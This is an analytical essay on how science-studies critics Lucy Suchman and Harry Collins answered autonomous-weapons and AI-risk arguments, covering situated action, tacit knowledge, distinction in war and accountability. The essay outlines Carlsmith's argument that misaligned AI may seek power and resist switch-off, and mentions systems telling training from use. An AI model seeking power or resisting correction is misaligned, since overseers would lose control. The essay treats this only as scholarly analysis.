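# How early science-studies critics of AI responded to autonomous weapons and AI risk

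## The critics, their first arguments and the case for AI as an existential risk

Lucy Suchman, an American anthropologist, and Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, were early critics of artificial intelligence (AI) who argued that its builders had misunderstood the people they were trying to copy. Suchman made her case in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) and Collins in *Artificial Experts* (1990). Both went on writing about AI for decades. Over the same years, other writers, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, developed what is now called the existential-risk argument, which holds that highly capable AI systems with unintended goals could permanently end human control or human life.

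Suchman and Collins both belong to science and technology studies, the field that investigates how scientists and engineers produce knowledge and machines and how society shapes what they produce. Its researchers mostly watch and interview people at work, and many decline on principle to judge whether the science is right. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, the doctoral thesis behind the book, acknowledged that principle but set it aside because she thought human action had a reality that the scientists' models ought to get right. Collins complained in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024) that most sociologists study how people receive AI and few ask what a machine would need to mimic human intelligence. Both therefore made claims about machines that could turn out true or false, which many of their colleagues were unwilling to do.

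### Suchman and the photocopier

Suchman came to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1979 as a doctoral student from Berkeley. In *Openings* (2018), she recalled that she had been looking for a corporation where she could study the everyday workings of power, and that she came to a computer laboratory by accident. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she stayed until 2000, the last eleven years as a principal scientist, and then took a chair at Lancaster University.

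Her study began after customers complained that a large new Xerox photocopier was too complicated. The machine had many features, but Xerox had advertised that users need only press the green button. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the enlarged 2007 edition of her book, Suchman recalls persuading her colleagues to install one at PARC and watching scientists and engineers struggle with it too. She concluded that the machine was hard to use because it was unfamiliar, and that users have to interpret any new artefact, however good its instructions are.

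Her colleagues meanwhile set out to build an "expert help system", a computer program attached to the copier that would coach people through each job. As Duguid (2013) puts it in *On rereading*, if the user could not understand the machine, designers could make a machine that understood the user. Her colleagues took their account of understanding from the AI research of the day. It held that a person who acts has a goal, forms a plan for reaching it and carries out the plan, and that to understand someone is to recognise the plan.

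Suchman thought this account was wrong about people. She opened her thesis with a contrast, taken from earlier anthropologists, between two kinds of navigator. The European charts a course and spends the voyage keeping to it. The Trukese navigator of the Pacific sets off towards an objective and steers by wind, waves, stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can at any moment point to where he is going but cannot describe his course. AI researchers had modelled all purposeful action on the European navigator. Suchman held that all action, however carefully planned, is basically like the Trukese navigator's.

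The thesis of situated action is that people use plans as resources and decide what to do by judging the circumstances. A shopping list, for example, is a useful plan, but it specifies only the intended result of the trip. The shopper still has to find the shelves and choose between brands. Afterwards the shopper can describe the trip as carrying out the list, but that description omits nearly everything the shopper did. Suchman thought AI researchers had mistaken this kind of summary for the mechanism that produces the action.

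The help system let her test the planning account, because its designers had built that account into a machine. The program asked users about their originals and the copies they wanted, then used the answers to select a plan, which was a fixed series of steps with conditions for each. Sensors in the copier detected a few physical changes, such as a closed cover or paper in a tray. After each change, the program checked the conditions from the last step backward until it found one that did not hold, then displayed the instruction for it. This could work very well. When two users repeated a job with a smaller image size, the display went straight to the Start button because they had already closed the cover over their document.

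Suchman videotaped people using the system for the first time. Some worked in pairs and had to explain to each other what they thought was going on. She set out the transcripts in four columns: the user's actions that the machine could not detect, the user's actions that it could detect, the machine's response, and the designers' reason for that response. Most of what helped Suchman understand a user's behaviour was in the first column.

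One pair wanted four copies of a document several pages long. They put only the first page in the tray, as older copiers required. The instruction was to load all the pages, but the sensors could detect only that there was paper in the tray, so the next instruction appeared and the machine printed four copies of that page. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked, and looked at the display. A bystander who knew the copier would have recognized the mistake from her question. The display showed that the copies had been made, and she took this as a yes. She then put in page two while the program was still at the step where the user removes the original, and the job stuck.

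Another pair had already made the loose master copy needed for two-sided copying from a bound book. When they ran the job again, their stated goal was the same as before and the program had no record of what they had done since, so it sent them back to the bound book. They tried to get past the instruction by opening and shutting part of the copier, and finally returned to the opening questions and answered that the document was not bound.

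Suchman traced these failures to an asymmetry between people and the program. Two people in conversation continually notice misunderstandings and fix them using whatever the situation offers, but the program had access to almost none of those resources. Errors that a bystander would have corrected in a second could end the session.

Suchman's evidence came from new users of one prototype with a handful of sensors. She granted that a designer could easily add a check for the single page, though she did not think every such trouble would be so easy to fix. Her argument makes two claims. The first is that machines of this kind had poor access to what their users were doing, a problem that better sensors and a memory would partly fix. The second is that no plan, rule or instruction can specify how it should be applied to an actual case, so whoever applies it must supply judgment. Better sensors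 would not answer the second claim, but that claim does not show that no machine could ever supply the judgment. Suchman did ask whether a device that behaved exactly like an intelligent actor would be intelligent, but in 1985 she called the question "somewhat moot", since engineers had trouble building a device that even appeared purposeful.

In 2007 Suchman still believed that the original argument held equally well, though her interest had moved from whether people and machines differ to how people draw the line between them. In April 2016 she presented the argument about rules at a United Nations meeting in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention.

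### Collins and tacit knowledge

Collins, of Cardiff University, came to AI through physics. According to Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (2021), he wandered through the science laboratories at the University of Essex in 1970 looking for a master's thesis topic, and ended up writing about a group trying to reproduce a new kind of laser.

The study grew into *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974). A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970, and Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Several had tried to build it from written sources alone, and none had succeeded. People learned to build the laser by visiting a laboratory that had one, by telephoning it, or by hiring someone who had worked there. Rivalry explains part of this, since some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully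 but volunteered nothing. But the laboratories with working lasers often did not know what made them work. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a successful laser, could not get it to run and gave up. Another laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and found the job impossible. An American laboratory successfully used lengths of aluminium banister rail for the same part.

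The successful builders had tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully state. Collins argued that all knowledge, however abstract, rests on it. A pupil learning to solve equations can be taught some rules, but must already know that *x* in chalk is the same as *x* in ink, that *x* keeps its value within one problem and may change it in the next, and so on without any obvious end. A list of such rules only grows more confusing as it gets longer. People acquire tacit knowledge as they acquire a language, by living among those who have it, so Collins calls much of it collective, meaning that it belongs to the group.

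The laser study shows that nobody had written the knowledge down, but not that writing it down was impossible. Collins noted that a later article gave scale drawings, a tool design and manufacturers' part numbers, and that an American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, though the laboratory's staff had begun by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. Some tacit knowledge can be written out with enough patience, but the argument against AI depends on tacit knowledge that nobody could write out in full.

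The AI of the 1980s relied largely on expert systems, programs whose authors interviewed a specialist and coded the answers as rules. In *Artificial Experts*, Collins (1990) argued that such machines have a built-in limit, because nobody can reproduce in symbols what a community knows. Following a rule well often means knowing when to break it, and members of a group learn this from one another without anyone spelling it out.

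Collins also wanted to explain why computers could nevertheless do so much in 1990. He argued that a machine can mimic people if they can mimic it, help it out or overlook its mistakes. Some human actions are already machine-like. A clerk adding a column of figures tries to do it the same way every time, so a device that reproduces the behaviour reproduces everything that matters about the action. In other cases, people do the missing work themselves and credit the machine with the result.

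In one of the smoothest sessions on Suchman's tapes, one user read the instructions aloud to her partner in small pieces, matched them to what the partner's hands were doing, and repeated "lift up and to the left" while the partner struggled with a latch. Suchman remarked that this user was completing what the design only attempted. Anyone who judged the help system by that session would have given it credit for that user's skill.

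Collins argues that machines fall short because they do not go through socialisation, the process of learning a group's language, judgment and morals by living among its members. If a machine could go through something equivalent, his objection would no longer apply. He has since conceded that current language systems come much closer to this than the programs he criticised in 1990.

### The existential-risk argument

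The case for AI as an existential risk starts instead with what would follow if machines became very capable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *Human Compatible* (2019). Carlsmith (2021) sets out its steps most carefully in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and updated in 2022. In outline, the argument has five premises, and the last draws the conclusion from the other four.

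1. AI systems may come to outperform people at the tasks that confer power. Carlsmith lists scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. He does not require what Bostrom calls superintelligence, an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain; it is enough to beat the best humans at some set of such tasks. Bostrom's grounds for expecting machines to go past the human level include speed, since a neuron fires at most some hundreds of times a second and a computer chip runs through about two billion cycles.

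2. These systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend. Carlsmith calls unintended behaviour "misaligned" when it comes from a problem with a system's objectives, which sets it apart from an ordinary breakdown.

3. Many different goals give a system reason to gain resources and avoid correction. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any aim. A system that plans ahead would therefore have grounds to seek them, and to resist anyone who tried to switch it off, whatever its final goal happened to be.

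4. Competition pushes developers to deploy such systems before anyone has solved the problem. Carlsmith's version adds that a safe system may be much harder to build than an unsafe one that still looks attractive to use.

5. Permanent loss of human control is therefore a serious possibility.

Premise 3 separates this argument from ordinary worries about faulty technology. Carlsmith contrasts AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. A capable system with the wrong goals would work against the people trying to contain it, so the usual expectation that people will notice a failure and fix it is less reliable.

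Carlsmith estimated probabilities for his premises, though he called the numbers highly unstable. He put the chance that such systems become possible and affordable before 2070 at about 65%. After estimating the remaining steps, each conditional on those before it, he arrived at a roughly 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by that date, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. These figures are one man's judgment, but they show that a proponent can doubt several premises and still think the risk too large to ignore.

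*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates these steps and adds the requirement that some systems have "situational awareness", meaning that they know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. The term can be confusing because armed forces, and Suchman in her work on weapons, use it to mean the understanding of an operational environment that a person needs to act rightly in it.

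Supporters often use an analogy that Russell calls the gorilla problem. The fate of the great apes now depends on a more intelligent species, so people should hesitate before putting themselves in the apes' position. Carlsmith finds the analogy suggestive but far from conclusive. He notes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Apes also had no part in designing humans, whereas people will shape the AI systems they build.

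### What a sceptic about machine abilities would have to show

Capability scepticism rejects claims about AI on the grounds that machines do not have, or cannot have, some ability. If this is true of the abilities premise 1 depends on, it undermines that premise. The rest of the argument then fails too, because the later premises are about the systems that, according to premise 1, may come to exist.

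The case for AI as an existential risk depends on machines having "the right abilities". Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher who sat on Suchman's thesis committee, became notorious for predicting that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster at chess. Collins retells the story with some sympathy. Dreyfus held that grandmasters take in the board as a whole, while a machine that calculates moves and counter-moves soon runs out of capacity. He may have been right about grandmasters, but machines beat them by calculating a little further ahead than people had thought feasible and estimating the strength of the positions they reached. Showing that a machine does not do something the way humans do is therefore not enough to show that it cannot do it.

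Carlsmith's definitions make the sceptic's task harder still. He counts a system as planning if it behaves enough like something that uses a model of the world to choose actions serving its objectives. He knows that people dispute whether even humans work like this, and replies that the difference does not matter if it has no effect on prediction. This is nearly the opposite of Suchman's approach, since she was interested in what the planning description leaves out. Yet Carlsmith also says that confusion about concepts such as planning and agency is one of the most likely ways for his argument to mislead. A critic who followed Suchman could raise this objection against premise 3 as well as premise 1.

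It also matters whether the sceptic says machines "do not" or "cannot" have some ability, because a better machine could make the first claim false, while the second needs a reason that covers designs nobody has thought of yet. Suchman wrote in 2018 that AI lacks the judgment needed to apply the laws of war "now and for the foreseeable future", which falls somewhere between the two. Some sceptical claims do not weaken the argument. For example, premise 2 is easier to believe if machines regularly misread what people want.

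Since 2010 Suchman has written about autonomous weapons, who is responsible for what people and machines do together, and the habit of treating "AI" as a single actor. Collins has written about deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) and large language models (neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language). In each of these texts, do Suchman and Collins answer the argument that AI could end human control, or do they repeat an older claim about what machines cannot do?

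## Can a machine tell a combatant from a civilian?

On 12 April 2016 Suchman took her argument about rules and judgment to Geneva, where diplomats were discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This United Nations treaty covers arms that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. In 1983 she had already helped found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that set out to address the growing reliance on computers in the control of nuclear weapons.

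Suchman (2016) argued in the briefing paper *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* that autonomous weapons could not obey the law of war and that states should prohibit them. Her argument covered weapons that attack people, including people inside buildings and vehicles, but not defensive systems that react to an unambiguous signal from an incoming uninhabited device.

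### The argument step by step

Her case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The law of war requires distinction: attackers must tell combatants from civilians and direct force only at combatants.

2. Distinction requires situational awareness, in the military sense of the term.

3. The law presupposes situational awareness in the people who apply it, and cannot fully specify it.

4. A machine can act autonomously only if its designers have specified, without ambiguity, the conditions for each action.

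5. Lawful autonomy in weapons is therefore not feasible, and states should prohibit such weapons.

Suchman's opponents accept premise 1. For premise 2, she borrowed a US Army writer's definition of situational awareness as understanding the environment "in all of its dimensions", including political, cultural, economic and demographic ones. Few infantrymen understand all of that, and the law still permits them to fight. She noted in 2020 that the term covers everything from a soldier's moment-to-moment grasp of the surroundings to a government's grasp of geopolitics. The narrow sense makes premise 2 more plausible, but the broad sense makes it easier to believe that no machine could have situational awareness. The argument must use one sense throughout, and the narrow one is fairer because soldiers meet that standard.

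Premise 3 applies Suchman's thesis of situated action to soldiers instead of photocopier users. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on "common sense" to identify civilians, and a 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant. Suchman did not consider this vagueness a defect. In her view, a general rule works because competent people can decide what it means in a given situation. A rule against shooting people who surrender, for example, could never list everything that counts as surrendering.

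Premise 4 makes the argument specific to machines, since the earlier premises would apply to any written rule. Suchman told the delegates that nobody has a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into a recognition algorithm. Cameras and heat sensors may detect that something is human, she said, but cannot make the distinctions among people that the law requires. Recognising uniforms would not be enough, because many fighters no longer wear them.

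Suchman's conclusion also depends on the assumption that armies would use these weapons where there are civilians, since a weapon that cannot tell fighters from civilians can still be lawful where there are none. She addressed this in a footnote, saying that the boundaries of combat zones are increasingly fluid. That is a reason to think places without civilians are becoming rarer, but some remain. Her definition also covers a weapon that attacks only tanks, since tanks have crews, although a tank is much easier to recognise as military than a man in ordinary clothes. The prohibition she asked for is therefore wider than her argument supports.

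### Unsolved or unsolvable

Suchman told the delegates that she was arguing "not on principle, but rather on empirical evidence". Near the end of the paper, however, she called machine distinction an unsolved problem at best and an unsolvable one at worst, and said that she considered it "unsolvable".

Her evidence came from studies of how people perceive, interact and interpret rules, and it supports premise 3 well. She reported no trial of a targeting system, but she judged that nobody had made progress in giving machines situational awareness in unpredictable surroundings. If she was right, engineers had not solved the problem by 2016. To show that they never would, she needed premise 4, a claim of principle about what machines are.

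Suchman's wording varies accordingly. In the paper's summary she raises "serious doubts" about lawful autonomy, but in its last paragraph she denies that anyone could encode the necessary abilities. In 2018 she said the testimony concerned the "impossibility" of automating situational awareness, but in the same paragraph she limited her claim to the foreseeable future.

Whether the problem is unsolved or unsolvable affects what governments should do. If it is unsolved, they have good reason to keep these weapons out of use until someone solves it. Suchman said that proponents should carry the burden of proof, which is enough to justify a moratorium. A permanent ban on grounds of distinction is justified only if the problem is unsolvable.

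### Software that meets its specification and still fails

Suchman drew another argument from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. In the essays that make up *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, the computer scientist Parnas (1985) explained why nobody would be able to trust the plan's software. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, and published the essays after resigning from the programme's advisory panel on computing.

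Parnas wrote that engineers could prove that certain small programs meet their specifications, but he found it inconceivable that anyone could do so convincingly for even a small part of the missile shield's software. Even a proof would not be enough, because the specification could be wrong or incomplete. Software for shooting down missiles has to make assumptions about the missiles, and an enemy could attack with missiles that don't fit those assumptions. The program would then meet its specification and miss. Suchman calls meeting the specification "correctness", and contrasts it with reliability in operation, which also depends on whether the specification fits the world. The photocopier help system had failed in this way when it followed its specification and printed the wrong copies.

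According to Parnas, software becomes reliable through repairs made in the field. The military sent programmers to Navy ships by helicopter, and he had heard of debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A nuclear war would be over too quickly for such repairs, and nobody could rehearse it. Suchman applied the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. She said that simulations can show that a weapon's software is correct, but that only repeated realistic trials or experience in use can show that it is reliable, and that neither is possible for complex weapons with deadly consequences.

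The comparison only partly holds. The missile shield would have fought one battle, whereas an army could use a targeting system hundreds of times and correct it in between. Parnas himself described flight tests of military aircraft software that closely approximate battle. It is much harder to stage a trial in which civilians behave as they do in a war, among opponents who are trying to fool the machine. "Not possible" is too strong, but improving the system would be slow, and corrections from actual use would come after it had killed people by mistake.

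Suchman added that the United States abandoned the initiative partly for this reason. Computer scientists disagreed about Parnas's verdict at the time. Bowyer (2002) describes a public debate, held by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the group Suchman had helped found, in which the chair of the advisory panel argued against Parnas.

### Classifiers that nobody gave a rule

Premise 4 describes the rule-based AI of the 1980s well, but by 2016 image recognition had largely stopped working that way. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), a short introduction to AI for diplomats from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains the newer method. Developers show a neural network millions of labelled pictures, and training adjusts the strength of the connections inside the network until it takes in the pixels of a picture and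 puts out the right label, such as "ball" or "lamp".

A machine can recognize a ball without anyone defining "ball," so the lack of a definition of "civilian" is not in itself an obstacle. Soldiers also tell civilians from combatants without one.

Suchman anticipated this objection in a footnote to the testimony. She wrote that machine learning does not solve the problem because learning algorithms still need "specified data formats rather than open-ended horizons of input". This reply replaces premise 4, that designers must specify the conditions for action, with the weaker claim that they must specify the format of the input. An engineer can decide that a system will receive video without deciding what it can learn from the video.

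The footnote is more convincing where the decisive facts lie outside the input. Drone video does not record what a man told his neighbour that morning, or that the cars outside a house have come for a funeral. More kinds of input would help, and many current models accept text, images and sound together and follow instructions in ordinary language. This brings them much closer to open-ended input than the classifiers of 2016 were. It does not show that they could judge a stranger's status correctly, but a fixed data format is no longer a good reason to say they could not.

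Premise 4 is therefore false as a statement about all machines, since a trained network acts on conditions that nobody specified. Such a network may also learn something its makers did not intend, which is premise 2 of the existential-risk argument.

### The 2018 primer and the American paper

Suchman returned to the subject as delegates prepared for a meeting in April 2018. In *Unpriming the pump* (2018), she criticised UNIDIR's primer and a new American position paper.

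UNIDIR opened the primer with recent progress, and its main example was DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Within three days it beat the previous version by 100 games to none. UNIDIR concluded that AI could solve narrow problems given a clear goal, a sufficiently constrained environment and a way to simulate what happens. Suchman thought delegates should have read those conditions as warnings about military use, but the primer gave the impression that a program's success at Go had changed the debate about weapons.

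Suchman also objected to UNIDIR's reasoning that people could give systems more autonomy as the systems became more intelligent, and that the systems would still achieve their goals. She called this a logical leap, and said that the debate over autonomous weapons depends on it. Systems had improved at tasks where someone could state the goal precisely and score the result. That did not mean they would succeed at a task like distinction, where nobody had managed to do either.

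The criticism of that sentence is fair, but the primer as a whole is more cautious than Suchman's account suggests. UNIDIR said that people choose how much autonomy to give machines, that every AI system of the time was limited to a single task or domain, and that many methods had problems with predictability and reliability. Suchman acknowledged the last two points but objected that UNIDIR had still started from AI's progress instead of its limits. UNIDIR also published a separate primer the same year, *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018). Suchman's own statement that AI had advanced "within highly constrained domains" is now dated too, because it is hard to apply to large language models that answer questions about law, medicine and programming.

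The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) was more openly in favour, urging other states to encourage these technologies and not to "stigmatize or ban" them. It argued that precision saves civilians. In Vietnam, for example, American aircraft had flown hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. More accurate weapons also allow smaller warheads. One missile then under development was meant to deliver a 10-pound warhead within a metre of its target.

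In her post, Suchman dismissed these claims as promises that critics had already answered at earlier meetings. She did not repeat their answers there, but gave her own two years later.

### Hitting a target and identifying it rightly

Suchman (2020), in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, argued that military claims about accuracy confuse whether a weapon hits what its users aimed at with whether they identified the target correctly. Better aim cannot make up for a mistaken identification. If analysts wrongly believe that fighters are sheltering in a house, a precise bomb will kill the family inside more reliably than an imprecise one would.

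This is Suchman's best argument about weapons, and it does not depend on any limit to what machines can do. It also works against much of the American paper. The identity of the Thanh Hoa bridge was not in doubt. The paper's guided missiles home in on a target "that the human operator intends to hit", so they improve the aim but a person still chooses the target. In other examples, sensors pick out tanks and armoured vehicles, which are relatively easy to recognise as military.

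However, her distinction does not answer the part of the paper about identification. The officials admitted that commanders sometimes mistake civilians for combatants in good faith. They suggested AI could help by searching hours of drone video for things human analysts would miss, and cited Project Maven, which the Pentagon had announced in April 2017.

Suchman examined Project Maven in the 2020 article. For the first training data, people labelled 150,000 images by hand in 38 categories, but the Pentagon released little about the categories. One report mentioned an "ISIS pickup truck". Suchman argued that a network can learn to find pickup trucks, but someone has to say which of them belong to ISIS and on what evidence. She found a similar problem in "activity-based intelligence", which treats unusual movement as a sign of hostile intent. An executive at the arms company Northrop Grumman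 had said that where enemies look like friends, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible". Suchman objected that software detects changes between frames of video, not actions in that sense, and that analysts then read those changes as movement and finally as a threat.

This gives her a better answer to learned classifiers than the footnote did. A network that learns from examples needs correctly labelled ones. Anyone can recognize a cat in a photograph, but a photograph rarely shows whether a man is a fighter, so a network trained on labellers' impressions learns to reproduce those impressions. To learn to tell combatants from civilians, it would need cases in which investigators had later established who the person was.

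Drone warfare offers few confirmed cases for training or checking a classifier. Suchman cites figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism on 3,341 people killed by drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. The Bureau identified 190 of them as children, 534 as civilians and 52 as high-value targets. It classed the remaining 2,565, about 77%, only as "other". If nobody knows who those people were, nobody can use their deaths to train or check a classifier. Governments could reduce this problem by investigating more strikes, though few have seemed eager to.

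Suchman went further, concluding from these figures that automating the analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" the problem. But people chose the targets in Pakistan, so the figures show how badly human judgment from a distance can go. "Other" also means unidentified, not innocent. A system that learned from the same analysts would repeat their errors, and its added speed could multiply them. A system trained on better evidence might do less harm than the analysts did.

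Suchman also asked readers to question whether categories such as "Islamic State militants" exist independently of the systems that classify people. This is hard to reconcile with the testimony, which assumes there is a fact about who is a combatant and that a machine would get it wrong. If the classification itself made someone a combatant, it could never be mistaken. She was probably not claiming this, since her examples are labels that intelligence agencies made up, and in 2018 she had called the laws of war "our best current hope" for limiting killing.

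Published evidence on automated target recognition does not yet show how well machines distinguish combatants from civilians. UNIDIR based its claim that machines "reliably perform better than humans" at image recognition on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose contents people can see for themselves. Maven was trained on thousands of hours of video from the Middle East, and its director admitted that it needed further work when the military moved it to a new area. That supports Parnas's point about specifications, but developers also made repairs between trials, which Suchman had said was impossible. Both pieces of evidence date from 2020 or earlier, and image recognition has improved since.

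### An illustration with invented numbers

Even a very good classifier would make many mistakes in a crowd where few people are combatants. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on both combatants and civilians, and it scans a crowd of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are combatants. On average, it would correctly flag 99 combatants and wrongly flag 99 civilians.

The classifier correctly flags 99 of the 100 combatants. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 civilians, or 99 people. Half of the 198 people it flags are therefore civilians, even though the classifier is as accurate as its makers claim.

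The result depends heavily on how common combatants are:

| Combatants among 10,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |

For only 1% of the people it flags to be civilians in a crowd with 100 combatants, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 10,000. Developers would need a very large number of correctly identified civilians just to check that it met this limit.

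Suchman did not make this calculation, although she warned in the testimony that profiles are prone to false positives. She quotes a related point that Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, made in 2017. He said that AI was hard to apply to terrorism because terrorism is very rare, whereas traffic happens every day and produces plenty of data. Schmidt was worried about having too few examples to learn from, but the arithmetic applies even to a well-trained system. It applies equally to soldiers, since a sentry who is right 99% of the time would make the same mistakes. The important question is whether the soldier or the machine can find out more before shooting.

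### Arkin's case that machines could do better

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Arkin writes that armies have killed civilians throughout history, and that a century and a half of humanitarian law has not stopped them. He lists causes such as revenge for dead comrades, poor training, unclear orders and pressure for a high body count. He thinks that if a machine could obey the law better than soldiers do, even if it were not perfect, there might be a moral duty to use it.

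Arkin gives several reasons to expect that a machine could tell a combatant from a civilian. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure. It may have better sensors than a person and combine more information faster, and it feels no fear or anger. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", people's tendency under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which he says contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

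Some of these reasons concern self-control, while Suchman's argument concerns recognition. A robot without anger will not massacre a village in revenge, but it may still mistake a farmer for a fighter. The ability to wait helps with both problems. In the illustration, a second check that was as accurate as the first and independent of it would leave about 98 combatants and one civilian flagged. But two looks by the same system are rarely independent, because a farmer carrying a long tool looks like a man with a rifle both times. Going closer or asking a question would help more than a second look from the same distance.

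Arkin concedes to his critics that target discrimination and recognising people who are out of the fight are "profound technological challenges", and he expects robots to surpass soldiers "not soon and not easily". His laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation, and he described this work as baby steps. Two years later Arkin (2015), in *Counterpoint*, proposed using such robots only alongside soldiers and in narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a demilitarised zone. He would limit them to high-intensity wars between states and keep them out of counterinsurgencies, where they would meet more civilians.

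That limit removes much of the apparent conflict. Suchman's evidence comes mainly from Afghanistan and Pakistan, where combatants hid among large civilian populations. Arkin would not use his robots there, but in places where most people are fighters, as in the top row of the table, and the calculation is much more favorable. He also supported a moratorium on developing and deploying these weapons until researchers could show that they protect civilians. In effect, both thought that machines were not yet fit for the job.

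Arkin and Suchman disagree about whether future machines could make this distinction. Arkin sees no fundamental scientific barrier, and says that calling the task impossible does not make it so. He wrote that if researchers believed machines could never do better than soldiers, even in narrow situations, he would conclude that they thought AI in general was unattainable. That does not follow, because a machine could be excellent at mathematics and poor at judging what a frightened stranger is about to do. But it is a fair challenge to Suchman's claim that the problem is "unsolvable", which has to hold for every future design. Her better arguments, about reliable labels and realistic trials, show that the problem is hard but not that it has no solution.

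Suchman grants that soldiers themselves find it increasingly difficult to tell combatants from civilians, but she never compares them with machines or says what would follow if a machine made fewer mistakes. She discusses an American strike in the Uruzgan district of Afghanistan in 2010 that killed 23 unarmed people, and Arkin cites press reports from the same year that blamed drone operators for Afghan deaths. Arkin takes such cases as a reason to look for something better than human judgment, while Suchman takes them as a reason not to give a machine the same video and the same suspicions. Neither cites a direct test, which would show soldiers and a machine the same scenes, with the status of each person already established, and count the errors of each.

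Passing such a test would answer the objection that machines can't tell combatants from civilians, but only for the situations tested, and other objections would remain. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Sparrow thinks critics have underrated the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings, but he still considers such targeting unethical because of the moral reasons behind the principle of distinction.

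## Autonomy and responsibility in human-machine configurations

The argument Suchman took to Geneva would fail if engineers built a weapon that could tell combatants from civilians as reliably as a good soldier can. She developed another argument with Jutta Weber, a science and technology studies scholar at Paderborn University in Germany. It would still hold, because it concerns what the people who work with the machine are in a position to decide and what they can fairly be held responsible for afterwards.

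### Autonomy as a capacity of an arrangement

Armed forces usually describe autonomy as something a machine has. In 2011 the US Department of Defense distinguished automatic systems, which follow a fixed program, from autonomous ones, which can pursue a goal in unpredictable situations. Its current definition of an autonomous weapon likewise depends on what the device can do on its own once someone has activated it.

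In *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), Suchman and Weber wanted to strengthen the case against automated weapons by widening the unit of analysis. Suchman calls this wider unit a configuration, an idea already present in the title of her *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*. It is an arrangement of people and machines that makes some actions and responsibilities possible and others not. She restated the idea in *Il/legal War*, her chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (edited by Bächle and Bareis, 2025), writing that autonomy is best understood as a capacity that a configuration enables and that neither a person nor a machine has alone. For any system that can kill, she asks how far the configuration allows people to be responsible and accountable.

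Her photocopier study offers a small example, though she did not use it this way. The help system that sent one pair of users back to a finished step worked smoothly for another pair, because one member of the second pair did the coaching herself. Both pairs used the same machine, so nobody could have predicted either session from what the copier could do on its own.

A drone operator who has an hour, several sources of intelligence and a commander who accepts refusals can decide whether to fire. With ten seconds and a quota of targets, the same operator hardly decides anything, yet the drone is no more autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, since somebody still presses the button.

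The argument is that the law of war requires people to answer for killing, and a person can do so only if they were able to judge whether the killing was right. That judgment takes information, time and the authority to refuse. On this view, if a human-machine configuration doesn't give people these, nobody can properly answer for the deaths, and states should not use it, however accurate the machine is.

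The argument does not assume any limit to what machines can do. It also does not assume that capable systems would resist correction, because it describes how people could lose control over the use of force to a machine with no goals of its own.

Because Suchman's argument for accountability does not depend on how well machines perform, Arkin could ask why accountability should matter more than lives. He thinks that using a machine that obeyed the law better than soldiers might be a moral duty. If such a machine killed half as many civilians as soldiers do, insisting on a person who could answer for each death would mean twice as many civilian deaths. One reply is that accountable people discover and correct mistakes, but that is a prediction about results, and it could turn out to be false if machines became good enough. Another is that people owe it to those they kill to make the decision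 themselves. This moral claim is close to Sparrow's, and Suchman would need it if machines became very good. She relies on the law's demand for accountability without saying which reply she would give.

A second objection is that somebody always launches the weapon and can answer for the launch. This is sometimes enough. A commander who releases a weapon for an hour over a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships has judged the attack in advance. A commander who releases one over a town knows much less. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who operates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, when or where. A commander who doesn't know this can answer for taking the risk, but has not judged whether to kill the particular person who dies.

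### Meaningful human control and the time it takes

Campaigners against autonomous weapons want to preserve "meaningful human control", which requires that a person be able to make an informed, accountable judgment about each use of force. According to Suchman, they chose the word "meaningful" to rule out the claim that any oversight at all counts as control. In February 2016 two United Nations special rapporteurs called for a ban on autonomous weapons that require no such control.

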